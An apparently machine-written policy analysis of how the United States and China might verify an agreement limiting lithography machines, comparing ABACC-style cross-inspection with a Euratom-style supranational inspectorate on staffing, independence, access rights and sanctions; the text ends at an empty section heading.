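# Cross-inspection or a joint supranational inspectorate for checking lithography machines in the United States and China

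## What would be inspected, and three ways to organise the inspectors

Lithography machines print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers, the thin discs from which manufacturers cut computer chips. Few companies can build the machines that print the finest patterns, and nobody makes advanced chips in quantity without them. The United States and its allies have therefore restricted sales of these machines to China. If the two countries agreed to limit the machines, or the chips made with them, each government would need proof that the other was complying, and inspecting the machines would be an obvious way to get it.

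Two nuclear inspectorates are models for organising that work. The Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), created in 1991, sends Brazilian inspectors to Argentine nuclear sites and Argentine inspectors to Brazilian ones. In the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), officials of the European Commission, the executive of the European Union, inspect nuclear plants in the member states under their own legal authority. Both bodies run safeguards, meaning the records, measurements, seals and inspections that show whether material or equipment is being used as declared. A lithography inspectorate would apply similar safeguards to lithography machines.

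As far as the public record of their talks shows, the United States and China have no agreement to limit or inspect lithography machines. The question is therefore what kind of inspectorate would work if they reached such an agreement.

### What the machines do

A lithography machine projects the pattern of one circuit layer from a plate, called a mask, onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. Other equipment fixes that layer in the silicon, and the wafer then returns to a lithography machine for the next one. A chip of the 7-nanometre class, a generation of chip technology, goes through more than 80 lithography steps, according to *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank.

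Shorter wavelengths of light print finer features. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the older kind, use light of 193 nanometres and focus it through lenses. The better ones, immersion machines, hold a layer of purified water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, the newest kind, use light of 13.5 nanometres, which almost every material absorbs, so they steer it with mirrors. Each EUV machine contains over 100,000 parts and costs between $150 million and $400 million. Only the Dutch company ASML ships them, and it also supplies about 90 per cent of immersion DUV machines.

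A chipmaker without EUV can still print fine patterns on an immersion machine by multi-patterning, which splits one dense layer into several sparser ones and exposes the wafer once for each. In a 7-nanometre chip, the dozen or so most critical layers need two to four exposures each. SMIC, a Chinese chip manufacturer, sold 7-nanometre chips in 2022 without any EUV machines. Fedasiuk and Torres cite estimates that its 5-nanometre process costs 40 to 50 per cent more than that of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and that as few as 20 per cent of the chips are usable. But SMIC and its main customer, Huawei, have accepted the extra cost and waste, so a limit that covered only EUV machines would miss most of what China can do.

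### Counting machines and reading their logs

Although the limit is on chips, inspectors would check machines, mainly because there are so few of them. China has hundreds of immersion machines, while Huawei alone was aiming for 1.6 million logic dies (the individual chips cut from a wafer) in 2026, and a smuggler could carry many of those in a suitcase. The machines stay where engineers install them and need specialised maintenance about every six months, which ASML often does on site. ASML therefore has sales and service records that an inspector could compare with a government's declaration.

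Counting the machines also gives an upper limit on output. The common ASML immersion machines print 275 to 330 wafers an hour, and Fedasiuk and Torres put the theoretical maximum at 2.4 million passes a year, which assumes the lower rate running nonstop. If a dozen critical layers need two to four passes each, one 7-nanometre wafer takes 24 to 48 passes on those layers alone. A machine used only for those layers could therefore handle them for 50,000 to 100,000 wafers a year. Real plants would manage much less, because machines have downtime and are needed for other layers too.

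The ceiling doesn't show what a plant actually made. To find out, an inspector would want the exposure logs, which record which wafers the machine printed, when, and with which mask. If a plant declares 100,000 wafers a year of an older chip whose dozen finest layers need one exposure each, its logs should contain about 1.2 million passes on those layers. If the plant was in fact multi-patterning 7-nanometre chips, the figure would be between 2.4 and 4.8 million, and the same wafers would return to the machine repeatedly with different masks. These numbers are illustrative. Nuclear inspectors do similar bookkeeping when they compare what went into a plant with what came out.

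Repeated exposures in a machine's log do not by themselves prove that a plant is making advanced processors, because memory makers also use multi-patterning. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told analysts in July 2026 that memory production was moving from multi-patterning to EUV. The inspected company controls the equipment that holds the log, so an inspector would need seals or tamper-proof recording to trust it. Owners can also upgrade their machines. A US rule of December 2024 restricted software that unlocks DUV machines for multi-patterning, but Fedasiuk and Torres report that Chinese engineers have continued to build their own tools. Inspectors would therefore have to check a machine's configuration as well as its serial number.

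Logs would also reveal a lot about how a company makes its chips. An inspector who read them in a rival's plant could bring back knowledge that both governments try to protect, so each has good reason to care who the inspectors are.

### How many machines China has, and who controls the supply

The latest estimate of the Chinese fleet comes from the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, a Washington group that wants tighter controls. According to *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*, an October 2026 Tom's Hardware article on the group's report, Chinese chipmakers imported 343 immersion machines from ASML between 2012 and early 2026. About 270 of them are NXT:1980i machines, which can do 7-nanometre work with multi-patterning. The total excludes machines in foreign-owned plants in China, and outsiders don't know how many of the counted machines are running.

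The group puts purchases of that one model at about 90 in 2024 and 89 in 2025. Tom's Hardware found the overall total plausible but warned that outsiders cannot reconstruct the yearly figures from ASML's accounts. Fedasiuk and Torres also estimate about 90 machines for 2024, but they applied China's 70 per cent share of DUV sales to the 129 immersion machines ASML shipped worldwide that year, so the match between the two estimates is weaker support than it looks.

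The count depends far more on which machines are included than on errors of this kind. In November 2023 ASML's China president said the company had installed 1,400 machines in China, according to TMTPost's *ASML Has Installed 1,400 Lithography and Metrology Machines in China* (2023), but his figure included every lithography machine as well as the instruments that measure wafers. An agreement would have to define which machines to include before any count could begin.

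Chinese-made machines complicate the count further. Tom's Hardware has identified Shanghai Aishengna as the maker of the first domestic immersion machines, and the trade publication Capacity gives reported output of five in 2026 and a projection of 20 for 2027. Those numbers are small compared with ASML's planned capacity of about 130 immersion machines in 2026, but ASML has no sales or service records for the Chinese machines, so someone would have to count them as they leave the factory.

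ASML says it has shipped no EUV machines to China, and it denied a US suspicion, raised in June 2026, that some had arrived there. American chipmakers can buy EUV machines, so the two countries' fleets differ in type as well as number, and the same rules would affect them unequally.

Export controls achieve part of what an agreed limit would, but without China's consent or access to Chinese plants. The Dutch government has barred EUV exports to China since 2019. The United States restricted exports of chipmaking equipment in 2022 and reached an informal understanding with Japan and the Netherlands in January 2023. The Dutch began requiring licences for the more capable immersion machines in September 2023 and for the NXT:1980i a year later, though they still approve some sales. Chinese firms stockpiled in the meantime.

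Congress is now considering a harsher measure. The bipartisan MATCH Act, introduced in April 2026, would ban the sale and servicing of immersion machines in China and give allies 150 days to adopt similar restrictions before the United States acted alone. The Dutch government has rejected the bill's reach beyond US borders as "unacceptable" and prefers to decide case by case, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). In late November, US lawmakers were discussing whether to attach the bill to December's defence spending bill, according to Bakolia in *ASML Caught in US-China Chip Battle*. China still accounted for 23 per cent of ASML's machine sales in the third quarter.

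IO+ reports that without ASML's maintenance, the output of Chinese plants would degrade within 12 to 18 months. That is the bill's purpose, but its servicing ban would also affect verification by removing from those plants the outsiders who see the machines most often.

### Where the talks between Washington and Beijing stand

The two governments are discussing other aspects of AI. They held one official meeting in Geneva in May 2024. The talks resumed after President Trump met President Xi in Beijing in May 2026, and the two sides talked again in September, just before Xi's visit to Washington, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

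That visit produced two commitments, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports in both governments' words. One is a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which the White House named the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred term for AI, and Beijing named the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. The other is a channel for each side to alert the other to AI incidents. The passages on AI contain no limit on chips or machines and no inspections.

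The November follow-up stayed within those bounds. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* pointed out that no written statement from the meeting includes that understanding. It is unclear whether the dialogue session planned for November took place separately.

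The two sides still disagree over chips. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports objections from two Chinese ministries. On the American side, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), who support the dialogue, argue in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that it should be an exchange of technical practice without bargaining, and that export controls should be handled elsewhere. On the Chinese side, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, identify verification and a lack of strategic trust as obstacles to arms-control talks. They are discussing nuclear weapons and AI, but both obstacles also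 apply to chip plants. A lithography agreement would require negotiations that neither government has said it wants.

### Three designs

Cross-inspection, in which nationals of each state inspect sites in the other, can take two forms. In the simpler form, party-on-party inspection, each government sends its own officials to the other's sites without an intermediary agency. Washington and Moscow did this under the INF treaty on intermediate-range missiles and the New START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. For lithography machines, American officials would read logs in Shanghai, Chinese officials would read logs in Arizona, and each team would report to its own government.

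Under a binational agency, each state's nationals still inspect the other state, but the agency, which the two states own equally, selects the inspectors and directs their work. ABACC works this way, though its inspectors are not permanent staff.

Euratom is the model for a supranational inspectorate, which has its own permanent inspectors acting under law that binds member states and companies directly. In a mid-1990s talk recorded in the Institute for Science and International Security's *Afternoon Session*, Marco Marzo, an ABACC official, said that Euratom deals directly with the plant operator and is responsible for the nuclear material, whereas in South America the national nuclear authorities stand between the operator and ABACC. A US-Chinese version would give inspectors from a new body legal authority to inspect both Intel and SMIC, regardless of either government's view of a particular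 visit.

ABACC is a joint agency, although people often describe it as two countries inspecting each other. Mutual inspection was the plan in the middle of 1990. In July of that year the governments asked technical staff, including Marzo, to draw up a common system of nuclear accounting. He recalled that they intended Brazil's Nuclear Energy Commission to inspect Argentina and its Argentine counterpart to inspect Brazil. They heard nothing of a new organisation until November. The presidents' declaration at Foz do Iguaçu that month led to negotiations on a formal treaty, which the two countries signed in July 1991 and which created the agency.

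The two sides did try the original plan. From December 1990 they ran what Marzo called a kind of ad hoc inspection regime, and in January 1991 they exchanged lists of nuclear sites and material. This lasted about a year, until the treaty came into force. Party-on-party inspection was therefore a step towards the agency, which began its own inspections in 1992 with 11 visits and made 186 in 1994. Marzo was speaking from memory some years later, but he had been present.

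The sequence is somewhat encouraging for the United States and China, since it suggests that two states can start inspecting before they have settled on an institution. But Brazil and Argentina had already sent delegations to each other's uranium enrichment plants in the late 1980s, before anyone was negotiating inspections. American and Chinese officials have no comparable practice of visiting each other's chip plants.

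### Four tests

Any of these designs can look sound on paper. Four tests help to tell how each would fare between rivals.

Independence is the inspectors' freedom from pressure, both by the state they inspect and by their own. An American official inspecting a Chinese plant may have much less to fear from Beijing than from a superior in Washington who wants a violation found, or who wants none found before a summit.

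Legal authority covers what an inspector may demand and what happens when someone refuses. An inspector might have the right to enter a plant, copy a log and seal a machine, or might need permission each time. The source of the right also matters, because a treaty between governments does not automatically oblige a private company to admit inspectors.

Decision rules determine how an inspectorate reaches a finding, its formal conclusion that a record, site or state does or does not comply. In an inspectorate with many members, a majority can outvote the accused state, but one with only two members has nobody to break a tie and would probably deadlock. Its governing body could then neither adopt a finding nor order the next step, even if the inspectors were honest and had full access.

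Legitimacy is the readiness of both governments and their legislatures to accept the inspectorate's authority and findings. On present evidence, this is the hardest test to pass in Washington. VOA reported in November that Trump had said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, and a permanent inspectorate with legal power over American companies would be hard to distinguish from that.

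## Who the inspectors are, who pays them and who directs them

Whether the United States and China would accept an inspectorate depends partly on whose citizens it employs and who gives them orders. ABACC borrows engineers from the nuclear industries of Argentina and Brazil for short missions, while Euratom's inspectors work full time for the European Commission. The choice between these arrangements affects how far either government could trust the inspectors' reports and how many lithography experts the inspectorate would need.

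### An ABACC mission from roster to report

The Argentine and Brazilian governments propose a list of inspectors, and the ABACC Commission, the agency's governing body, approves them. The Commission currently has four members, one from each country's foreign ministry and one from each country's nuclear authorities, according to ABACC's staff page. Each country therefore has a say over who inspects it. When a site in one country is due for a visit, ABACC's secretariat, its executive office in Rio de Janeiro, picks inspectors from the other country's half of the list.

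The people on the list have other jobs in the two countries' nuclear industries, and the secretariat calls them in for particular missions, according to ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025). The list had about 70 names in the mid-1990s. In 2008 the ABACC Commission appointed 16 more inspectors, bringing the total to 98, according to a profile of the agency by NTI, an American nuclear security non-profit. At the end of 2024 the list had 53 Brazilians and 47 Argentines. The secretariat had used 27 of the Brazilians and 28 of the Argentines that year.

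Marzo said in his mid-1990s talk that the secretariat tries to send one expert in safeguards and one person who knows how to run or design the kind of plant being inspected. The safeguards expert concentrates on the books and measurements, while the plant expert looks for undeclared design changes. A lithography team could divide the work in the same way, with one inspector comparing exposure logs against production records and a lithography engineer looking for upgrades to the machine.

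At the site, the inspectors audit documents, count items, take measurements, check seals and collect samples. They then return to Rio to write a report with a first assessment of what they saw. Marzo said ABACC wanted inspectors who think, not "robot inspectors" who only fill out forms. Officers at headquarters make a second assessment from the accounts and send the result to the national authority of the inspected country.

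ABACC has no laboratories of its own. It sends samples from Brazilian plants to Argentine laboratories and vice versa, so neither country analyses its own material. Marzo called this complicated and expensive, mainly because of the transport. A lithography version would send wafers or log files from a Shanghai plant to an American laboratory, which would give a rival the knowledge that each government fears inspectors will take home.

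The inspectors' own countries pay their salaries, and ABACC pays for travel and a daily allowance, which Marzo described as very good. This keeps the agency's costs low. Its budget in the year he spoke was $3.5 million, and its 2007 work plan and budget came to no more than $3.3 million, according to NTI. The permanent officers in Rio earned about twice the average for similar jobs in Argentina and Brazil, and the Brazilians paid no Brazilian tax. Marzo said the salaries were meant partly to make the officers independent.

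There are twelve of these officers, six from each country, and eleven administrative and support staff. An Argentine and a Brazilian share each technical sector: planning and evaluation, operations, nuclear accounting, and technical support. The two most senior officers swap the posts of Secretary and Deputy Secretary every year. Working alongside a colleague from the other country makes it harder for an officer to suppress an unfavorable report about his own.

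The table shows how the work grew. An inspector-day is one inspector working for one day. On design visits, inspectors check that a plant matches the design its operator declared.

| Year | Inspections | Design visits | Inspector-days on site | Inspector-days in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 5 | 6 | 28 | 114 |
| 1993 | 24 | 11 | 106 | 373 |
| 1994 | 113 | 73 | 562 | 1,506 |
| 1995 | 139 | 5 | 683 | 1,489 |
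| 2024 | 112 | 61 | 543 | 1,222 |

The figures up to 1995 come from Marzo and those for 2024 from the annual report, where the last column is called "availability". Each day on site needed about three more days of preparation and report-writing in 1992, but little more than one in 2024. The 2024 figures are higher than usual because inspectors were at Brazil's Angra 2 power station almost continuously from April to September, while the plant moved spent fuel into dry storage. ABACC reports 119 inspections, 98 inspectors and 75 facilities for 2025.

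Argentina had 50 of the 75 facilities in 2024, but Argentine inspectors did most of the work because Brazil accounted for 387 of the 543 inspector-days on site. A US-Chinese agency with equal numbers of officers from each side could easily have a similar imbalance, because the two countries' fleets of lithography machines differ in size and type. The country that received most of the visits might well resent the imbalance.

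### Keeping a visit secret from half the office

A shared office creates a problem for unannounced inspections, because half the staff are citizens of the country about to be inspected. ABACC began unannounced inspections in early 1995 at a Brazilian uranium enrichment plant on a naval base. Marzo was then the Brazilian officer in planning and evaluation, and his Argentine counterpart was a Mr Biaggio.

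Biaggio would tell Marzo that he intended to inspect the plant within the next four weeks. He then organised the visit himself, and Marzo heard nothing more until it was over. Biaggio's team consisted of an Argentine inspector and an Argentine ABACC officer, so no Brazilian needed to know the date. The inspector spent a day travelling from Buenos Aires to Rio and half a day preparing, then flew to São Paulo and drove to the plant. The visit took ABACC about three days. The operator learned of it only when the team arrived, and could delay entry for no more than two hours.

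Marzo still knew the month of the visit, and had promised to keep it to himself. He did not explain what the Secretary would know in years when a Brazilian held the post. ABACC had not tried the arrangement in Argentina, because the enrichment plant there was closed for reconstruction. However, ABACC has continued to make unannounced inspections. It made 17 in 2024, 15 of them in Brazil.

It would be harder to copy between the United States and China. Argentines can enter Brazil without a visa, as Marzo pointed out, but a visa application from an American inspector would warn Beijing that a visit was coming. Inspectors would need long-term visas obtained well in advance. Even then, Chinese border officials would see them arrive, so the agency might have to bring in teams regularly and choose the plant only after each team had landed.

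Euratom needs such precautions less. On its careers site, the European Commission profiles a Romanian inspector who plans and coordinates short-notice inspections for the whole safeguards directorate. Romania is one of 27 member states, so her nationality matters for only a small share of the visits. In an inspectorate with two members, any American or Chinese planner would be a citizen of one of the two countries inspected.

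### Euratom's staff

Under the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016), the European Commission recruits Euratom's inspectors, and member states do not nominate them. Before an inspector's first assignment in a member state, the Commission must consult that state, and this consultation covers all the inspector's later assignments there. The state can object to an inspector but has no veto under the treaty. In ABACC, by contrast, the receiving state's representatives sit on the body that approves inspectors.

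Euratom's inspectors were for a long time a permanent corps, as most accounts describe them, but recent recruitment is more mixed. In 1989 a British minister told Parliament that 16 British citizens were serving as Euratom inspectors, all of them permanent European civil servants, according to Hansard's *Euratom safeguards inspectors*. In January 2026 the European Commission (2026) advertised five inspector posts and gave priority to existing officials and people who had passed its entrance competitions. Anyone else would get a contract of one to four years, extendable once by up to two, and would have to think about the next job almost from the start.

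These five posts are in a unit of about 40 staff that inspects enrichment, fuel fabrication and reprocessing plants in six countries, including France and Germany. A second unit inspects reactors and waste repositories and covers several hundred places, according to another notice from the European Commission (2026). The January notice gives neither a staff total for the directorate nor an annual number of inspections, so a direct comparison with ABACC's 119 is not possible.

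The inspectors prepare their visits in Luxembourg, travel alone or in teams, write the reports and follow up any problems themselves. Much of the checking takes place before anyone travels. The UK government's *Nuclear Safeguards Bill Fact Sheet Euratom Safeguards Inspections* (2018), published while Britain was still a member, describes how plant operators submit their accounts electronically and software checks them for errors and matches each declared shipment with a receipt at its destination. Lithography machines could fairly easily be checked the same way. When the operator of one plant declared that a machine had left, the operator of another would have to declare that it had arrived.

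Neither the treaty nor the January notice includes a rule on whether a French inspector may inspect a French plant, and the practice is unclear. This matters little for Euratom, because it could assign all its inspectors outside their own countries and still have plenty of people for each visit.

If an inspectorate with only the United States and China as members barred its staff from inspecting their own countries, only Chinese inspectors would visit American plants and only Americans would visit Chinese ones. This would amount to cross-inspection by permanent employees. Without such a rule, Washington might receive a clean report on SMIC from a team made up entirely of Chinese citizens, and would have little reason to believe it. Teams of one American and one Chinese inspector would avoid both outcomes, but one member would always be a citizen of the host country and could warn the plant.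 The inspectorate could limit that risk by telling the team its destination only on the day of the inspection.

### What keeps an inspector honest

The argument for cross-inspection is that inspectors want to catch the other side breaking the rules. Marzo said that ABACC's inspectors were proud to represent their countries and felt a large responsibility, because a nuclear weapon in the neighbouring country would be very bad for their own. The argument for a permanent corps is that the institution pays and promotes its inspectors, so they have less to gain from pleasing any government.

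ABACC depends on both motives. Its inspectors come from the rival country, but they count as officers of the secretariat during a mission, and the people who direct them can have long careers in the agency. Marzo, for example, was a planning officer in the mid-1990s and signed the 2024 annual report as Secretary. ABACC's *Messages from the Secretaries* attributes the agency's credibility to its independence and to continuous political and financial support from both governments.

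The evidence that this works is encouraging but limited. At a public talk, Marzo was asked whether the governments tried to influence ABACC. He said he had never felt any pressure and thought the same was true of the Argentines. He was a serving officer at the time, and he explained that both governments wanted to show the world that they took the arrangement seriously. He also said he didn't know what would happen if relations went bad. Relations between the United States and China are already bad, so his experience is a weak guide to how their inspectors would behave.

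False alarms are the main danger of relying on rivalry. Suppose inspectors visit 100 plants a year and two are cheating. Inspectors eager to find violations might report 90 per cent of the real ones but raise an alarm at 10 per cent of the honest plants. They would accuse about 12 plants a year, 10 of them innocent. More cautious inspectors might report 60 per cent of the real violations and raise an alarm at 1 per cent of the honest plants. They would accuse about two plants a year, one of them innocent.

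These rates are invented, but the pattern holds whenever cheating is rare, because there are many more honest plants to accuse. Lithography would make the problem worse, because an American inspector could honestly mistake a Chinese memory plant's multi-patterning for work on advanced processors. A second assessment at headquarters, like ABACC's, would help filter out such mistakes, since officers from both countries would work there. It would help less if the two officers sided with their own governments.

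The cautious officials would instead miss 40 per cent of the violations on any one visit. Repeated visits reduce that risk. If the visits were independent, a plant that cheated continuously would have only about a 6 per cent chance of escaping detection three times in a row (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). In practice the chance would be higher, because a trick that fooled the inspectors once would probably fool them again. Officials who return to the same plants each year may also give managers the benefit of the doubt to stay on good terms.

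A government could also use its own citizens to conceal its violations. Cross-inspection protects well against this at the site, because American inspectors never visit American plants and so can't overlook anything there. The protection is weaker in the office, where an American officer could leak the date of a visit or play down a report. This is why ABACC needed Biaggio's secrecy and why it sends samples across the border.

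A permanent corps has no such barrier unless it adopts a rule about nationality. Without one, it depends on inspectors refusing when their home governments ask for favours. Secure employment and a good salary make refusal easier, but a Chinese or American inspector would still have relatives at home and would probably want to work there again. A state can also have some influence over who is hired, as at Euratom, where candidates must pass security vetting that involves their member state's administration.

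Neither ABACC's roster nor its use of the other country's laboratories protects inspectors from pressure by their own government to exaggerate or keep quiet. They work for employers in their own country, and their government can leave them off the next list. If both governments wanted inspectors to keep quiet, cross-inspection could fail completely, because neither side's inspectors would have a reason to inspect thoroughly. Permanent staff would be more likely to resist such pressure, provided the two governments could not dismiss them for an unwelcome report.

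Marzo mentioned another safeguard that would not transfer. He said the nuclear community in Argentina and Brazil was so small that everyone knew everyone who could enrich uranium, and that nearly all of them worked with ABACC as advisers or inspectors. A secret programme would have had trouble hiring staff unnoticed. The ABACC Commission also set up a group of enrichment experts from both countries, who met about every six months to discuss and criticise the agency's methods. American and Chinese lithography engineers work in much larger industries separated by export controls, so an American would be unlikely to notice if a few dozen specialists in Shanghai changed jobs.

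### Finding people who understand the machines

ABACC can recruit from its own two countries because their nuclear industries built or ran the plants it inspects. A lithography inspectorate would have a harder time recruiting because the people who know the machines best work for ASML or its customers. An engineer from Intel who inspected SMIC would be examining a competitor on behalf of a government that wants to restrict it. An ASML engineer would also have a conflict of interest, because reporting a violation might cost the company sales in China, while a report against a Chinese-made machine might damage a new competitor.

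Euratom hires people who are not experts and trains them as inspectors. Applicants for the January posts needed either a post-secondary diploma or a school-leaving diploma and three years' relevant experience. A technical background was helpful but not required. New inspectors go through a training programme and make their first visits with experienced colleagues. For more specialised work, the directorate hires people who already have the skill and trains them in the rest of the job. In September, for example, the European Commission (2026) advertised a post for someone to help specify and test surveillance equipment, who would then qualify as an inspector.

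Trained auditors could do much of the work of inspecting lithography machines, such as checking serial numbers, inspecting seals and comparing logs with a plant's declared output. But it takes a lithography engineer to tell whether someone has modified a machine or tampered with its logging system. Pairing one generalist with one specialist, as ABACC does, would limit the need for these scarce engineers to half of each team.

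That need depends far more on whether the inspectors are on a roster or a permanent staff. If a pair of inspectors spent one day, twice a year, on each of the 343 immersion machines in the latest estimate for China, the inspections would take 1,372 inspector-days on site. At ABACC's 2024 ratio of 2.25 days of work for each day on site, the total would be about 3,090 days. ABACC called in 55 inspectors in 2024 for 1,222 days, or about 22 days each. A roster working at that rate would need about 140 people, 70 of them lithography engineers. A permanent staff whose members each worked 200 days a year would need 15 or 16 people, about eight of them engineers.

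The estimate is rough, because one visit could cover several machines, which would lower the numbers, while American plants and Chinese-made machines would raise them. Still, a permanent corps would probably need about a ninth as many engineers, though they would have to give up their jobs and their knowledge would go out of date as the machines changed. The inspectorate would have to pay enough to compete with chipmakers and keep retraining its engineers. Even ABACC, whose inspectors stay in the industry, trained 51 of them in 2024. In August 2025 it taught 12 Brazilians about the surveillance systems in Argentine plants (ABACC 2025), and in October 2026 it ran a basic course for ten new Argentine inspectors.

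The inspectorate could also hire from other countries, for example retired ASML engineers from the Netherlands. Euratom's inspectors must be citizens of a member state, but with 27 members it has less need to recruit elsewhere. Dutch engineers would be citizens of neither the United States nor China, so they could visit plants in both countries and would face less pressure from the two governments. ASML would still have an interest in the results, as would the Dutch government, which decides on ASML's export licences. The inspectorate could reduce the conflict of interest with ASML by making engineers wait several years after leaving a toolmaker or chipmaker before becoming inspectors, but a longer wait would make their knowledge more dated and leave fewer candidates.

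## The right to enter a site and to punish a breach

Even a well-staffed inspectorate achieves little if a plant manager can turn its inspectors away. When a company refuses entry to Euratom's inspectors, the European Commission can go to court. ABACC has no court and must take a refusal to the governments of Argentina and Brazil. This difference matters for the United States and China because neither country's law gives an outside inspectorate any direct power over a private chip plant.

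### How Euratom gets its inspectors in

Euratom's powers come from Articles 77 to 85 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community*. Under Article 77, the European Commission must satisfy itself that nobody diverts nuclear material from its declared use and that companies and states keep the promises Euratom has made to foreign suppliers. Those promises are a large part of why the system exists. Södersten (2019), in *The Changing Landscape of Non-proliferation and the EU*, a legal study for Sweden's nuclear regulator, explains that the United States was the leading supplier of fissile material in the 1950s and demanded the right to inspect what it exported, but the member states preferred their own inspectorate.

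Some of Euratom's founders also wanted to stop Germany from building nuclear weapons in secret, but the Euratom treaty does not ban nuclear weapons. Euratom's inspectors check whether a declaration is true, and other rules determine whether the declared use is allowed. A lithography inspectorate with the same mandate could confirm that a plant was making exactly the 7-nanometre chips it had declared, but it would need a separate rule to decide whether the plant had exceeded the limit.

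The next articles put duties directly on companies. Under Article 78, anyone who sets up or runs a plant that uses nuclear material must declare its basic technical characteristics to the European Commission. Companies that chemically process irradiated fuel must also get their techniques approved. A similar approval rule for lithography would require chipmakers to get permission before upgrading a machine, which would help control changes to DUV machines after delivery.

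Article 79 requires companies to keep operating records and produce them for the European Commission. Companies tell their own government what they have sent, but the government doesn't have to pass the records on. Article 80 lets the Commission order companies to put surplus fissile material into supervised storage, though Södersten reports that it does not use this power. A similar rule might be more useful for lithography, because inspectors could check a spare machine in a sealed warehouse much more easily than one in a working plant.

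Under Article 81, inspectors who show a document proving their authority have access "at all times" to all the places, data and people that safeguards require. They need no evidence of wrongdoing. Södersten contrasts this with European competition law, under which the European Commission investigates suspected infringements. The right also covers plants that a state owns outright. A member state can ask for its officials to accompany the inspectors, provided this causes no delay.

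If someone opposes an inspection, the European Commission must apply to the President of the Court of Justice of the European Union, who decides within three days whether to make it compulsory. If waiting would be dangerous, the Commission can issue a written order itself and seek the President's approval afterwards. In either case, the national authorities must make sure that the inspectors get in. The Commission has no police force, so even this system relies on a national government obeying a European judge.

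At a lithography plant, a three-day delay in access would matter more for evidence than for production. A machine running nonstop at 275 wafers an hour could make 19,800 passes in three days, less than 1 per cent of the theoretical annual maximum of 2.4 million. But an engineer could alter the exposure log within minutes. Inspectors could tolerate a delay of a few days if the machine continuously copied its log to a sealed recorder that the inspectorate controlled, but without one, a few hours might be too long.

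Member states' willingness to admit inspectors has also depended on the inspectors' nationality. Södersten reports that the European Commission assigns inspectors to duties in their home countries. During the Cold War, some member states wanted their own nationals to carry out inspections because they feared that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites, would send Soviet citizens. The United States and China would probably have similar fears about each other's inspectors, however clear the legal right of entry was.

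### Punishing states and companies

Euratom inspectors report any infringement to the European Commission, which can issue a directive under Article 82 that gives the member state a deadline for ending the infringement. If the state misses the deadline, the Commission or another member state concerned can take the state straight to the Court. In ordinary European Union cases the state first receives a formal opinion and has a chance to reply. Södersten thinks the treaty's founders left out those steps because they considered nuclear infringements urgent.

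The European Commission can also punish the company itself under Article 83. The sanctions, from mildest to most severe, are:

- a warning
- the loss of special benefits, such as financial or technical assistance
- up to four months under an administrator or board, chosen jointly by the European Commission and the member state
- the removal of some or all of the company's nuclear material

The list of sanctions does not include fines. An appeal to the Court suspends the sanction unless the Court orders immediate enforcement. The member state must make sure that the company complies.

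The toughest case Södersten describes involved a German fuel company, ANF-Lingen. It had sent nuclear material to its American parent company by mistake, without declaring the export to the European Commission or entering it in its own records. Although the company reported the error as soon as it found out, in August 1990 the Commission placed part of its operations under a board of administrators for four months.

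ANF-Lingen asked the Court to annul the European Commission's decision to impose a four-month sanction. It argued that the export was an accident, that the infringement was already over and that the penalty was disproportionate. The Court rejected all three arguments in 1993, more than two years after the Commission had imposed the sanction. It held that any infringement of the accounting rules by a company was serious, and that administrators could help prevent another one.

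ANF-Lingen's offence was bad bookkeeping, and nobody had tried to make a weapon. Punishing such offences this severely would cause trouble between rivals. If a joint inspectorate put administrators into SMIC because of a missing log, Beijing would probably see it as an American attempt to damage a competitor. ANF-Lingen could at least appeal to a court that both it and the European Commission accepted, but it is hard to think of one that Intel, SMIC and both governments would accept.

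The European Commission has usually used the mildest sanction, a warning. In 2006 it issued one to the company running Sellafield, the British nuclear site. The company sued, arguing among other things that the Commission lacked the power to impose such measures, but it dropped the case in 2009, before the Court ruled on that argument.

The European Commission's *Commission Decision (Euratom) 2021/1802* (2021) records a more recent warning to a research centre in Portugal. The centre had not submitted a correct and complete description of its installation on time, and it could not produce a full inventory of its nuclear material from its accounts. The Commission told it to correct these failures as soon as possible and to report on its progress within three months, after which the Commission planned to check the results itself. The Portuguese government received a copy of the decision but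 had no role in making it.

Sanctions beyond a warning are uncommon, according to Södersten, although Euratom's 161 inspectors carried out 1,234 inspections in 2014. Kilb (2015), in *Nuclear safeguards in the European Atomic Energy Community (EURATOM)*, compares Euratom's legal powers to those in European competition law and argues that they explain why inspectors have not detected a major diversion since 1958. Kilb worked for Euratom, and it is also possible that inspectors missed a diversion or that no member state wanted to attempt one. Södersten considers the risk of nuclear proliferation within the European Union minimal.

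Some of these sanctions would suit lithography better than others. Warnings would be easy to issue. Withdrawing assistance could mean stopping ASML's maintenance, but this would take months to have much effect and would not affect Chinese-made machines. Removing a machine would be slow and expensive, so inspectors would more likely disable and seal it in place. That would be a severe penalty for a chipmaker, so an inspectorate that could impose it would need a quick appeal process to correct mistakes.

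### Keeping the rules up to date

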